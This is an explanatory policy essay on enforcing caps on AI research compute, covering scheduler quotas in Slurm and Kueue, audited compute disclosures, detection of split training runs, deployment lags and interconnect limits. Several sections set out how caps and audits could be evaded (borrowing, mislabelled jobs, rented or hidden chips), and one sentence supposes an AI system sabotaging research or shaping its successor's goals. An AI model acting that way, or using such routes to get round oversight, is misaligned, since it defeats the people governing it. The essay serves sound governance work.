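AI developers commonly schedule jobs on their clusters (sets of machines run as one system) with one of two open-source programs: Slurm, which comes from scientific supercomputing, or Kubernetes, which was originally built to run online services. In his notes on AI supercomputers, the engineer Glenn Lockwood lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft AI among the companies that train on Kubernetes. Black Forest Labs, which makes image models, uses Slurm for training and Kubernetes for serving customers. A company could cap compute in either program by changing its settings.

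### How a job reaches the chips

A job passes through four stages: submission, admission, placement and running. At submission, a researcher submits a file that specifies the program, the number of chips it needs and usually the job's queue. The scheduler can reject the file immediately, for example if it requests more chips than the team may ever use. At admission, the scheduler compares the request with the team's quota and lets the job go ahead or keeps it waiting. Placement assigns the job to particular machines. Once the job is running, the scheduler can still kill it.

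Slurm handles all four stages. Kubernetes has its own scheduler for placement, and many operators add a program called Kueue to control admission. *No Idle GPUs* (Kafonek and Dorsey, 2026) describes how this works at Runway, which trains video-generation models. Kueue intercepts each job before Kubernetes creates any of its containers (the packages in which Kubernetes runs programs) and holds it until there is enough quota. Admission is the best stage to apply a cap because a waiting job has used no compute and has no work to lose.

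A quota is only a number in the scheduler's settings, however, and may not match the available hardware. Runway's engineers have seen Kueue admit jobs when no machine was free to run them, so they block any settings change that would make the quotas add up to more than the company's chips. Amazon's managed service built on Kueue does allow quotas to exceed the hardware, as a way to plan for future capacity, according to AWS's *Maximize HyperPod Cluster utilization with HyperPod task governance fine-grained quota allocation*. A cap set as a share of total quota would then allow more than that share of the hardware. If the quotas on a 10,000-chip cluster add up to 12,000 chips, a research quota of 20% of that total is 2,400 chips, or 24% of the hardware.

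### Slurm: chips at once and minutes in total

Slurm can limit an account, including all the users under it, or a class of work that users choose when they submit a job. *Resource Limits*, by SchedMD, the company that maintains Slurm, describes two limits that could serve as compute caps. GrpTRES limits how many chips a group may use at once, and when the group reaches that limit, new jobs wait. GrpTRESMins limits the total chip-minutes of the group's past, present and future jobs. When the group reaches that limit, Slurm kills its running jobs and starts no more.

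The limit on total minutes can allow more compute than it appears to, because Slurm may discount past use. Slurm takes the total from the records it uses to set priorities, where past use decays with a chosen half-life so that a busy month does not count against a team for ever. Suppose the limit is 672,000 GPU-hours and the half-life is one week. A team at its limit has about 0.41% of its recorded use removed every hour, which frees enough to keep about 2,770 chips running indefinitely. The same allowance spread evenly over two weeks would support only 2,000 chips. Administrators can avoid this by switching off the decay for a class of work and resetting its total at the start of each period.

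Slurm users disagree about whether this amounts to a quota. In January 2026, Palancher announced an add-on for GPU-time quotas on the Slurm mailing list, in *Announcing slurm-quota*, saying that Slurm did not enforce them itself. A reader at the University of Oslo pointed to GrpTRESMins, and Palancher replied that this limit loosens over time unless the administrator disables decay completely. The add-on checks the quota when a user submits a job, but Slurm does not repeat the check when it requeues an interrupted job, so the add-on counts the extra use but cannot refuse it. Large training runs crash and restart often, so a cap needs a check at every restart.

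Administrators must also decide what happens to a job that would cross the limit partway through. Normally, Slurm starts a job if any allowance remains and kills it when the allowance is gone. In "safe" mode, it starts a job only if the allowance covers the job's full time limit, and then lets it finish even if an administrator lowers the quota. No work is lost, but some allowance may go unused. With 100,000 GPU-hours left, a job that requests 2,000 GPUs for 60 hours cannot start, because it might need 120,000. Researchers can mostly avoid this by splitting long jobs into shorter ones that each end at a checkpoint.

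Slurm can also limit the size or chip-minutes of a single job, but this does not cap a training run, because a developer can split the run into a series of jobs that Slurm counts separately.

### Kueue: quotas that teams can lend

A Kueue quota is the number of chips that a queue's jobs may use at a given moment. Kueue's reference documentation calls this the nominal quota and also defines a borrowing limit and a lending limit. None of the three tracks cumulative use.

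Queues in the same group, called a cohort, can use each other's spare quota. In an example from Kueue's *Cluster Queue*, one team has a quota of 9 processors and another has 12. When the second team has nothing running, the first can use all 21. With a borrowing limit of 1, the first team can use only 10. If the administrator leaves the borrowing limit blank, a team can borrow everything the others are not using, and if the lending limit is blank, the others can borrow a team's whole quota.

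If an administrator turns on preemption, Kueue can recover borrowed chips by evicting running jobs to make room for others. According to Kueue's *Preemption*, the standard method considers jobs from borrowing queues first, then those with the lowest priority, then the most recent arrivals.

Runway gives each important team a reserved queue that cannot borrow, and runs everything else from a shared queue with a small quota and permission to borrow. In Kafonek and Dorsey's example, three teams have reserved 80, 40 and 32 GPUs but are using 64, 24 and 0. The shared queue can borrow the 64 idle GPUs until the teams that reserved them want them back.

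To cap research, the scheduler should give it a quota but a borrowing limit of zero, and let customer service borrow whatever research leaves idle. *Preemptible TrainJobs with Kueue, Checkpointing, and Inference Coexistence*, a guide from Alauda, which sells a Kubernetes platform, describes the opposite arrangement in the same software. Its training queue has a quota of zero but borrows chips whenever inference is not using them, so reading the quotas alone would wrongly suggest that no training could take place.

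Some settings take a team's past use into account without limiting how much it can use. Kueue's *Admission Fair Sharing* describes a feature that records each team's use, discounts older use and admits jobs first from teams that have used less. NVIDIA offers a similar feature that adjusts how teams share chips beyond their quotas. Like the weights in an operating system, both features affect scheduling only when teams compete for chips.

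An operator who wants Kueue to enforce a total must add a separate counter. Kueue lets an outside program approve or reject each job before admission, and an administrator can close a queue and either let its running jobs finish or evict them. A design from LF AI & Data, a Linux Foundation group, sets budgets in GPU-hours. It estimates each job's use at admission by multiplying the number of chips by the expected running time, then corrects the estimate later with the actual time. For clusters with several kinds of chip, Kueue's *Share Quotas Across Resource Flavors* explains how to count each kind as a different number of "credits" against a single quota, much as a treaty might count H100-equivalents.

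### Starting and stopping a whole job

A large training job has to start on all its chips at once. HAMi, an open-source project for sharing AI chips, points out that an eight-chip job that gets only seven holds them without being able to run. Schedulers for AI work therefore wait until all the chips a job needs are available, a method called gang scheduling.

Slowing only some of a running job's chips is just as wasteful, because the whole job moves at the speed of its slowest chip. If the operator slows 200 of a job's 2,000 chips to half speed to save 100 chips' worth of computing, the job loses 1,000 chips' worth of work. It also saves no GPU-hours, because all 2,000 chips stay reserved. Stopping the job and restarting it on 1,900 chips would come much closer to the intended reduction. Some jobs can also grow or shrink while running, but Kafonek and Dorsey describe Kueue's support for this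 as still maturing.

A job that stops without warning loses everything since its last checkpoint. If a 2,000-GPU job saves its state every hour and is stopped at a random moment, it loses half an hour of work on average, or 1,000 GPU-hours. A warning lets the job save first. Slurm can give a job notice before preempting it, but the default notice is zero.

Switching between jobs also takes time. At Runway, a new job can take 20 to 30 minutes to start running after a preemption begins, because programs need time to shut down and one eviction may trigger others. On 2,000 chips, a half-hour switch wastes up to 1,000 GPU-hours.

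Developers have to prepare for sudden stops even without a cap, because machines fail. Lockwood notes that a training job under Slurm crashes if one of its machines does. On Kubernetes, a program called Ray can restart the lost part of the job on a spare machine while the rest stays up. A team that already saves checkpoints to survive failures would lose little additional work when a quota runs out.

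A quota in GPU-hours also changes how many chips are worth using. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BOA Constrictor*, studied companies that rent GPUs on a budget. Training on *k* chips runs *s*(*k*) times as fast as training on one, but *s*(*k*) is usually less than *k*, so the job's total GPU-hours grow by a factor of

*k* ÷ *s*(*k*)

A job that runs five times as fast on eight chips as on one uses 1.6 times as many GPU-hours, so a cap would give researchers a reason to run jobs on fewer chips for longer. Li and colleagues' scheduler takes this into account, and in some tests it finished jobs in the same average time as existing schedulers on about half the budget. Better scheduling could recover some of what a company loses under a cap, though the gain may be smaller for a single frontier run that needs thousands of chips to finish in time.

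### Two weeks with a 20% research quota

A cluster of 10,000 chips can supply 3,360,000 GPU-hours in two weeks:

10,000 chips × 14 days × 24 hours = 3,360,000 GPU-hours

A research quota of 20% is 672,000 GPU-hours, which is enough to run 2,000 chips for the full two weeks or all 10,000 for 67 hours. In Slurm, the administrator would enter it as 40,320,000 GPU-minutes.

Suppose the researchers use 3,111 chips on average and run out of quota at the end of day nine. If their jobs save their progress hourly and get no warning, the stop destroys about 1,560 GPU-hours of work, or 0.2% of the quota. The 3,111 chips are then free for five days. Customers or other permitted users may have enough work to keep them all busy. If they have none, about 373,000 GPU-hours go unused, 11% of what the cluster could have supplied over the two weeks.

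Spreading the research evenly would not necessarily reduce this idleness. If customers need 6,889 chips throughout, holding research to 2,000 leaves 1,111 idle for 14 days, which is the same 373,000 GPU-hours. Even pacing helps if customers want more chips during the first nine days, because research would otherwise be using them. However, a limit on how many chips research can use at once does not let researchers catch up. If they use only 1,500 chips in the first week, they permanently lose 84,000 GPU-hours of allowance.

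Borrowing can let a team exceed its cap without anyone breaking a rule. Suppose research has a Kueue quota of 2,000 chips and customer service has 8,000, with the borrowing limit left blank. If customer service needs only 5,000 chips on average, research can use the other 5,000. Over two weeks, research could use 1,680,000 GPU-hours, two and a half times the intended limit, while its quota stays at 2,000 chips. Kueue reports borrowed quota separately, so anyone who checked actual use would see the excess.

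The loosest settings let researchers use the whole cluster if nobody else wants it. The table shows the most that researchers could use in these two weeks if customers needed no chips and they started with no recorded use themselves.

| Setting | Most research possible (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|
| Slurm or Kueue: 2,000 chips at once, no borrowing | 672,000 |
| Slurm: 672,000 GPU-hours in total, no decay | 672,000 |
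| Slurm: the same total with a one-week half-life | about 1,500,000 |
| Kueue: quota of 2,000 chips, unlimited borrowing | 3,360,000 |
| Slurm or Kueue: fair sharing based on past use, with no quota | 3,360,000 |

Only the first two settings keep research within 20%. Slurm can apply them together, which would suit a regulator who wants to limit both total compute and the largest run. A limit of 4,000 chips at once and 672,000 GPU-hours in total would let researchers catch up after a slow week but prevent them from using the whole cluster for one model.

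### How busy real clusters are

The amount of compute lost by forbidding research to borrow chips depends on how many would otherwise be idle. Runway reported in April 2026 that its reserved queues, borrowing and preemption had raised GPU utilisation by more than 20 percentage points, to roughly twice the industry norm. It did not publish the percentages, but the norm it used must be about 50% or less, since utilisation cannot exceed 100%. *Building flexible GPU clouds with HAMi at DaoCloud*, a case study from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, reports average utilisation above 80% at a Chinese cloud company after it began to share chips between jobs. Both figures come from companies describing their own successes, so they probably reflect what good scheduling can achieve more than how the typical cluster performs.

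Utilisation figures may also measure different things. Utilisation can mean the share of peak speed that chips achieve, the share of chips that jobs have reserved, or the share of time the chips are active. A GPU-hour quota counts reserved chips, whether or not they are busy.

Runway's experience suggests that a research cap could be more expensive than the arithmetic implies. Runway filled its idle chips with experiments, evaluations and other work that could be interrupted. Many of these jobs would count as capabilities R&D under a cap. Customers' requests are a poor substitute because they have to be answered when they arrive, and there may be few of them at night. A company under a cap would need other interruptible work that the rules permit, such as large batches of non-urgent customer jobs or research purely on safety.

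Regulators would also have to know how idle a cluster was before the cap. In Dean and Larsen's illustration, ordinary idleness is 7%, far below what Runway's comparison implies for the industry. If a company's real figure were 30%, regulators who assumed 7% would attribute 23 percentage points of idleness to the cap that it did not cause.

### Several jobs on one chip

Large training runs use whole chips, but small experiments and lightly used models often share a chip. The scheduler then has to assign each program a fraction of the chip, and something has to keep the program within that fraction.

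Until recently, NVIDIA's open-source KAI Scheduler only made sure that the memory requested on each chip did not add up to more than the chip had. A program that requested two gigabytes could still use all of the chip's memory. In May and June 2026, NVIDIA merged code that connects the scheduler to HAMi-core, a software library that enforces memory limits. KAI passes the limit to the container, and the library intercepts each request for the chip's memory and blocks any that would exceed the limit.

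The integration limits memory but not arithmetic. CNCF (2026) describes HAMi-core as able to limit both, but the HAMi project lists limits on computing units under KAI as still to be explored. Kubex, which sells GPU management software, warns that programs sharing a chip in this way can still compete for its computing power. A program with half of a chip's memory could do nearly all of the chip's arithmetic while the other program is idle. If the scheduler counted each hour of that program as half a GPU-hour, a compute cap would undercount its use by almost half.

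Hardware partitions are stricter. NVIDIA's method, MIG, divides a chip into isolated parts, but CNCF's *NIO improves GPU utilization for autonomous driving workloads with HAMi* notes that these parts come only in preset sizes. A simpler rule for a compute cap would count the whole chip as research use whenever a research job uses any of it.

A container can also display the correct memory limit without enforcing it, so Song, in *HAMi-core and KAI Scheduler*, recommends testing the limit by having a program request more memory than it is allowed. In Song's test, the request failed as it should. But in August 2026 the developers were still working on enforcement for containers that run without administrator rights. CNCF's *Does Kubernetes DRA replace HAMi* (2026) calls scheduling "still only half the problem", even though Kubernetes can now track shares of a chip itself.

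HAMi-core runs inside the container it limits, and a label can exempt a single container or a whole group of them. This design is reasonable for colleagues who want to avoid crashing each other's programs, but under a compute cap it would let the people subject to the limit control it.

### Administrators, labels and other clusters

Slurm gives administrators several ways to loosen a cap. It does not enforce account limits until an administrator turns enforcement on, and changes to the limits take effect immediately. For a class of work, an administrator can set a factor that doubles an account's chip limit, or another that makes the jobs count for less. If the second factor is zero, the jobs add nothing to the recorded time. These settings have ordinary uses, such as free time on a test queue, so a suspicious one may be hard to spot unless the company records every change and the reason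 for it.

Tightening a cap can be slower than loosening it. When an administrator lowers a limit in Slurm, running jobs continue, and the lower limit applies only to new ones. Kueue generally leaves running jobs alone too, as Runway's engineers found. A quota cut in the first week of a two-month pretraining job might therefore not affect that job at all. A regulator who wants a faster reduction has to require the company to stop jobs that are already running, with enough notice for them to save a checkpoint.

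Labels are a weakness even when the administrator is honest. In Kueue, the researcher's job file names the queue the job should join. An administrator can restrict each queue to certain groups of users, which prevents researchers from casually using the customer queue but doesn't establish what a job is for. The LF AI & Data design treats a missing label as a violation, but an incorrect label would pass. Labels can also fail by accident. SchedMD warns that a Slurm limit on one GPU model does not apply to a job that requests a GPU without specifying the model, and suggests a check at submission that makes users specify it.

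Inference is especially hard to label because a company may run a model for months as a single job on the customer queue. If its researchers also query that model and train the next one on the answers, the scheduler still records only a customer job. An outside auditor would need records of individual requests to detect this.

Finally, a scheduler counts only the jobs that go through it. Runway's engineers say that Kueue does not account for GPUs used by debugging sessions and system programs. A company that uses Slurm at one site and Kubernetes at another has to combine their records to enforce a single total. A company can also rent more chips elsewhere, usually within one or two minutes, according to Li and colleagues. If the researchers who ran out of quota on day nine rented 2,000 chips for the remaining five days, they would gain 240,000 GPU-hours, or 36% on top of their quota. This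 use would appear on the rental company's bills but not in the cluster scheduler's records.

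## Checking a company's compute records

A scheduler doesn't track rented chips, and it relies on the labels that researchers give their jobs. Capping a whole company's compute therefore requires one set of records that covers everything the company runs and that outsiders can check. Under the AI Futures Project's scheme, called "verified compute allocation disclosures," the company regularly reports what share of its compute went to each purpose, and an independent auditor checks the report. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that outsiders can verify now or in the near future.

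### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI has already promised a share of its compute without giving anyone a way to check. In July 2023, it set up a team called Superalignment to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and said it would dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured by then to the problem over the next four years. By the end of May 2024, both of the team's leaders had resigned and OpenAI had dissolved the team. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote on leaving that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that the team's allocation never came close to 20% and that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

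OpenAI's pledge to give 20% of its compute to alignment research came with no public accounts and no auditor, so outsiders had to rely on departing staff and unnamed sources to learn whether the company kept it. The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. If a company's compute grows tenfold, 20% of the original amount is 2% of the new total. A cap set as a share of a company's compute needs a stated total, a stated period and someone outside the company who can check both.

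### Logging every job

Dean and Larsen's scheme, published in November 2026, starts with a database of everything that runs on the company's chips. Each entry gives the type of chip, the GPU-hours, the time and the person or account responsible. For a research job, the entry also identifies the code and data, any AI agent that started the job, and any jobs or agents that the job started. Without those links, an auditor might see thousands of small jobs and not know that they belonged to one project.

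For inference, the entry records which model ran, how many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) it processed, and whether the output is used for training. A scheduler cannot detect when a customer's job also supplies training data, but this last field would show it.

The log is incomplete for customers with zero-data-retention agreements, because the company does not keep the text of their requests. An auditor can see which account sent each request and how many tokens it used, but not what it was about. The auditor would have to confirm by other means that the account belongs to a real customer.

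### Converting chips and classifying work

Companies use several kinds of chip, so the next step is to convert all the GPU-hours to a common unit such as H100-equivalents. The conversion ratio can change the result considerably. Suppose a company has 6,000 older chips, which count as one unit each, and 2,000 newer ones, which count as two, for a total of 10,000 units. If research uses 1,000 of the newer chips, its share is 2,000 units, or 20%. But if a newer chip actually does three times as much training work as an older one, research is using 3,000 units out of 12,000, or 25%. A company could make its research share look smaller by assigning its most underrated chips to research, which is a good reason for Dean and Larsen's requirement that it publish its ratios.

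The company then sorts the work into capabilities R&D and everything else. AI classifies most jobs, and people check or decide some of them. Capabilities R&D includes training, experiments, and generating or filtering data. Dean and Larsen admit that they have no crisp definition and that many edge cases exist. They think the exact boundary matters little as long as a company cannot make large capability gains with compute it has classified as something else.

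That condition is hard to meet for safety research, because much of it also makes models more capable. In its earlier proposal for minimum shares, from August 2026, the AI Futures Project suggested requiring companies to publish the code and results from their safety compute, with limited exceptions. Auditors would then only need to check that the company had published the work, not decide whether it was about safety. A company that used this compute for capabilities research would pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors.

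Publication may lead a company to keep its best algorithms out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which makes the experiments less relevant to its real systems. The Project would therefore start with a safety minimum of about 5%, low enough to be tolerable even if all of it went to capabilities, and raise it only if the arrangement worked.

The last category is idle compute, such as spare chips and machines under repair.

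### Moving compute to other uses

Dean and Larsen illustrate the cap with two disclosures from an imaginary company:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Customer inference that later feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer inference | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that watch for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research with little effect on capabilities | 4% | 11% |
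| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows together give the fall from 66% to 20% that Dean and Larsen use as their headline.

The idle share stays the same because the cap limits only one use of the chips. On a cluster of 10,000 chips, 4,600 would move to other uses. About 3,200 would go to customers, 700 to misuse classifiers and 700 to research that does little for capabilities.

Whether the chips would stay busy depends on demand. In the example, each permitted use grows by a factor of about 2.7, which simplifies the arithmetic but is probably not a forecast. A company with 2.7 times as much compute for customers might have to cut its prices or offer services that use more compute per request, and demand would still drop at night. But the company would earn something from the chips, which makes a cap much easier to accept than an order to switch them off.

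Customers should not necessarily get most of the compute. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modelled a developer that divides its chips among capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, a regulator limits how much service customers can lose and how long any new capability can be delayed. Moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cut the modelled chance of catastrophe from 75% at full speed to 51%, or from 25% to 14% when the starting risk was lower. Both results were within one percentage point of those from the best rule Gan tested that also took compute from capability research.

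The percentages depend on how productive the model assumes safety research to be, and its limit on delays excludes a long slowdown by assumption. Even so, Gan's result is a reason to question the example above, where customers receive about 70% of the reallocated compute. If extra safety research provides most of the benefit, auditors should put at least as much effort into checking the share of compute used for safety as the share used for capabilities.

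Under a proposal from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, the government would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds. Once a company crossed a threshold, it would have an incentive to move resources to other work, such as serving customers and building new applications. A company might not face a cap for some time, but the records would have to exist before then, or nobody could tell how much compute it had moved.

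### How much delay a 15% cap would buy

Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems take over AI research and make each other more capable at an accelerating rate. Dean and Larsen think a year is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the time to put a more durable policy in place.

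A forecast like this needs assumptions about when AI will automate research, how strongly progress depends on compute, and how much capability research continues under other names. The last assumption can matter a lot. In its August estimates for a 5% research share, which started from the point at which AI fully automates software engineering, the Project assumed that safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of the company's compute would, doubling the effective research share.

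A simpler calculation gives a delay of similar size. Cutting research from 66% of compute to 15% reduces research compute by a factor of 4.4. If the company's total compute triples every year, research compute will return to its original amount after about 16 months. If the total doubles every year, this will take almost 26 months. A company whose progress depended only on research compute would fall behind its old schedule by at most that long, and would then advance as fast as before.

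*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) supports the assumption that the earlier pace would return. In its model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon, which is the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. A share cap reduces research compute once but does not change how fast it grows afterwards, so it would delay progress without permanently slowing it.

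However, this model rules out an explosion driven by better software alone, the case that most worries the AI Futures Project. If AI researchers could make themselves much more productive on the chips they already had, a calculation based on the growth of compute could be badly wrong. The estimate of a year suggests only that the effect is probably more than weeks and less than a decade.

### Publishing and auditing the figures

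The company would publish its allocation regularly, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, an estimate of its error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. Dean and Larsen would also have the company describe a sample of about 30 projects it had classified as research with little effect on capabilities. The sample would be random but weighted toward projects that used more compute.

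Thirty is enough to catch fairly small amounts of mislabelling. If a fraction *f* of this compute really went to capabilities R&D, the chance that at least one such project appears in the sample is

1 − (1 − *f*)³⁰

The chance of finding a mislabelled project is 79% if *f* is 5%, and 45% if *f* is 2%. After six reports, or about three months, the chance rises to 97% if *f* is 2%. These figures assume that a reader would recognise a mislabelled project from its description, which is optimistic when the company writes the descriptions.

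The sample also leaves out the compute used to serve customers, which is far larger. In Dean and Larsen's second disclosure, serving customers uses 51% of the compute. If a twentieth of that were actually generating training data, the company would be using an extra 2.6% of its total compute for capabilities R&D, an eighth more than it reported. To check this category, the auditor has to work from accounts, payments and token counts.

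In August, the AI Futures Project proposed giving auditors the kind of access a privileged employee has, so they could confirm that customer inference really was for customers. It thought staff interviews and whistleblower protections might be enough if the penalties for lying were harsh. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI #197* that OpenAI has announced it will allow some form of embedded evaluators, though evaluators who test models do not necessarily get to see how the company uses its chips.

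False reports also need to carry heavy penalties. Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosures in the safety frameworks that California's frontier AI law already requires, then move them to financial filings or a new law with stronger penalties. The California law sets penalties of up to $1 million, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026). That is about the price of 32 H100s, so it would hardly deter a company with hundreds of thousands of chips. A false statement to investors can cost a company much more and make its executives personally liable.

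### Where research could hide

Dean and Larsen do not think their basic method could verify a real slowdown, because a binding cap would put companies under much more pressure to cheat. Lifland divides the auditor's task into confirming that the company uses the visible compute as it claims, and confirming that there is no other compute.

The first check fails when work is misclassified. If capabilities researchers have run out of allowance and safety researchers have chips to spare, people will start to describe their projects as safety research, and some will believe it. Dean and Larsen worry about this type of evasion in particular because it can happen without anyone deliberately deceiving the auditor.

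Dean and Larsen's other main concern is outside compute. A company could rent chips or buy the results of another firm's work, and neither would appear in a log of its own machines. Here too, the people involved may think of the purchase as ordinary business. Dean and Larsen recommend that each report explicitly state that the company is not using outside compute in this way and is not misclassifying capabilities R&D. An executive who signs the statement then has a reason to check that it is true.

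Chips can also be missing from the log or wrongly listed as idle. If all the chips listed as idle in the second disclosure were secretly doing capabilities R&D, capabilities R&D's share would be 27% instead of 20%. An auditor can compare the log with purchase records and electricity use, but would have to find an entire undeclared data centre by other means.

The AI Futures Project points out that a company expecting a pause might generate large amounts of training data beforehand and save it for later. Its disclosures during the pause could then all be accurate while it kept some of the benefit of its earlier research. To catch this, an auditor would need logs from before the cap began.

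Dean and Larsen argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat. This is an estimate, not a result from an actual audit. If it means 6% of all the company's compute, a company that reports using 15% for capabilities R&D could be using 21%. If it means 6% of the compute reported for R&D, the true figure would be at most about 16%.

The other figures in the disclosures are shares of total compute, so a regulator would be wise to assume the larger error. It could then set the reported limit at 9% to be confident that the true share stays below 15%, though this would stop some permitted research at honest companies. If it left the reported limit at 15%, the true share could reach 21%. In the simple calculation with compute tripling each year, that would reduce the cap's maximum delay from about 16 months to between 12 and 13.

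### Jobs split up to stay under a limit

Auditors need a way to detect training runs split into smaller jobs mainly when the law limits the compute used in each run. If the law instead caps the share of a company's compute that goes to research, all the smaller jobs count towards the same total.

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes a way for cloud providers, which rent out chips, to detect developers who hide large training runs. It compares the problem to money laundering, where criminals break up large transactions to avoid reporting rules. A developer could split a training run into pieces and run them one after another, or at the same time under several accounts. A developer could also disguise training as some other kind of work.

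The method uses technical records that providers mostly already keep, such as the hardware a customer requested, how long the job ran, and how much data moved between machines. It does not need the customer's code or training data. But it assumes that providers verify their customers' identities and share information about large jobs with one another or a regulator. Seferis and Fist also assume that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training, and that a developer wants to finish within about 18 months.

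A provider first sorts jobs by measuring each one's total computation, speed and bandwidth between machines, and comparing each measurement with a threshold. If a job exceeds all three thresholds, or the customer says it is training, the provider classifies it as training. If it exceeds only one or two, the provider classifies it as "potentially training". The threshold for total computation has to be well below the legal limit so that the provider still notices the pieces of a split run. For a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest a threshold of 10²⁴.

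The second step is to look for jobs that might belong together. For each customer, the method groups suspicious jobs that ran one after another, and jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a certain amount of data. It also checks combinations of the two. If a group's total computation or average speed is too high, someone inspects the jobs.

The speed threshold should be low enough that a developer who stayed below it would need at least three years to train a frontier model, by which time the model would be out of date. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP over three years, the speed would be

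10²⁶ FLOP ÷ 95 million seconds ≈ 10¹⁸ FLOP/s

or about 2,100 H100s at 50% utilisation.

Disguising a training run does not help a developer much, because the developer can add fake activity but cannot remove the computation that the training needs. A run with added fake customer traffic is still too large and too fast.

Seferis and Fist support these claims by reasoning through possible evasions. They did not test the method on a dataset or run an experiment, so they have no error rates. Some cloud companies have published job records, but those records do not resemble frontier training. The argument that the method would miss few large runs is fairly persuasive if its assumptions hold, but the number of false alarms is more uncertain.

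Seferis and Fist accept more false alarms to miss less, arguing that only a few companies can afford frontier training and that inspecting them would not cost much. But a chatbot running on 5,000 H100s at 50% utilisation would exceed the speed threshold from its first day. A company that used half its compute to serve customers would constantly trigger the alarm with permitted work. Inspectors would then need something like Dean and Larsen's logs to find out what the flagged jobs were doing.

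The method also relies on a provider that is independent of the developer. A developer that owns its data centres would be reporting on itself, so the auditor would still have to verify the records.

Seferis and Fist acknowledge that the method would fail if the separate pieces of a training run exchanged almost no data. When they wrote, researchers had cut the traffic between sites about 500-fold, but only for small models on four servers of eight chips each. Rahman's later modelling, which uses more recent techniques, suggests that training spread across many small sites is feasible at a much larger scale, though less efficient than training in one place.

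### Capping compute or holding back models

Some people would rather restrict which models a company may use for AI research than how much compute it may use. A nine-month deployment lag, for example, would allow only models at least nine months old to help with the research. A freeze would instead bar any model above a set level of capability. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, favours blocking the internal use of models over reallocating compute, mainly as part of a system in which permission depends on risk assessments.

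In August, the AI Futures Project itself set out much of the case for a lag. Its modelling suggested that, compared with minimum shares for customers and safety, a lag would allow faster progress at first and slower progress once AI became very capable. The Project prefers this pattern because the later stages are more dangerous, and because time is more valuable when capable AI systems can help with safety research. With a fixed research share, most of the extra time comes early on.

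A lag would also delay the point when an AI system could sabotage research or shape the next model to share its goals. The public would probably get new models before the company's own researchers could use them, which would give society more time to respond. People who doubt that AI will greatly accelerate AI research have less reason to object, since by their reasoning a lag would do little harm.

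Lifland and Dean reply under their forum names in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026). Although they advocate the cap, they consider it only about as good as a lag or slightly better, and say they may well change their minds. Leaving politics aside, they would use both, because a cap slows research immediately while a lag has more lasting benefits. They think the two are close enough that advocates should push for whichever is clearly more feasible.

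A lag would still require compute audits. Lifland points out that an auditor would have to confirm that no internal job was running a restricted model. The auditor would also have to check that researchers were not getting the same help through the company's public service or from a competitor's model, and that the company had no hidden chips. Someone would still have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research, whether or not safety work and testing were exempt.

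Hidden chips might matter more under a lag than under a cap. A company that hid 1% of its compute could exceed a 15% cap by only one percentage point, but the same chips might be enough to give its best researchers a model the rules bar them from using.

Lifland also objects to policies that delay only large training runs. Researchers would keep finding better algorithms during the delay, and the company could use them all at once when it got permission to train. Capabilities might then jump, and rivals could steal the improvements before the company used them. A cap on all capabilities R&D reduces this build-up by also limiting experiments, but the auditor must then look at thousands of small jobs as well as the few large ones.

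## Limiting how chips are connected

Schedulers and audits both depend on someone knowing what each job is for. A limit on the links between chips can work without that knowledge, because serving customers requires far less traffic between chips than training does. If the links between groups of chips are slow enough, each group can still serve customers at full speed, but the groups can't efficiently train one large model together.

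Such a limit caps the size of a training run, not the total compute used for research. A company with a 20% research allowance could leave a fifth of its chips fully connected and put the rest in groups with limited connections. The fully connected chips could serve customers whenever researchers had nothing to run, so the rule would not force any chips to sit idle. Researchers could not use the other chips for a large run, but they could still run small, uncounted experiments on them.

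### How much traffic training needs

A large model has to be spread over dozens of chips, which need very fast links to one another in both training and inference. Separate copies of the model, however, need to exchange data only during training, when they combine their weight adjustments after every step.

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates how much more traffic is needed to train DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights, than to serve it. At two bytes per weight, the adjustments to the weights come to 1.34 terabytes, which each copy of the model has to both send and receive at every training step. If a step takes ten seconds, that is about 270 gigabytes per second. A group of 72 chips serving the model produces at most around 720,000 tokens per second, or 1.4 megabytes per second at two bytes per token. Training therefore needs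 nearly 200,000 times as much traffic.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured a similar gap on a much smaller scale. On two machines with two chips each, training a model with 8 billion weights sent one to three gigabytes per second between the machines, while answering text requests averaged about ten kilobytes per second. Generating images used more, peaking at 700 kilobytes per second. They suggest a hard limit of one megabyte per second, which all their inference jobs stayed under once the model had loaded.

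DiLoCo is a training method designed for slow links. Each copy of the model trains alone for many steps before the copies combine what they have learned. In a test with 500 steps between exchanges, DiLoCo cut total traffic from more than ten terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The remaining traffic came in bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes per second, which the monitor easily detected.

Detecting a run is easier than stopping it, however. Under a limit of one megabyte per second, the ordinary run's ten terabytes would take almost four months to send, while DiLoCo's 100 gigabytes would take about 28 hours. Judging by its traffic, the ordinary run lasted about an hour and a half, so the limit would have made it take around 2,000 times as long, but the DiLoCo version only about 20 times as long.

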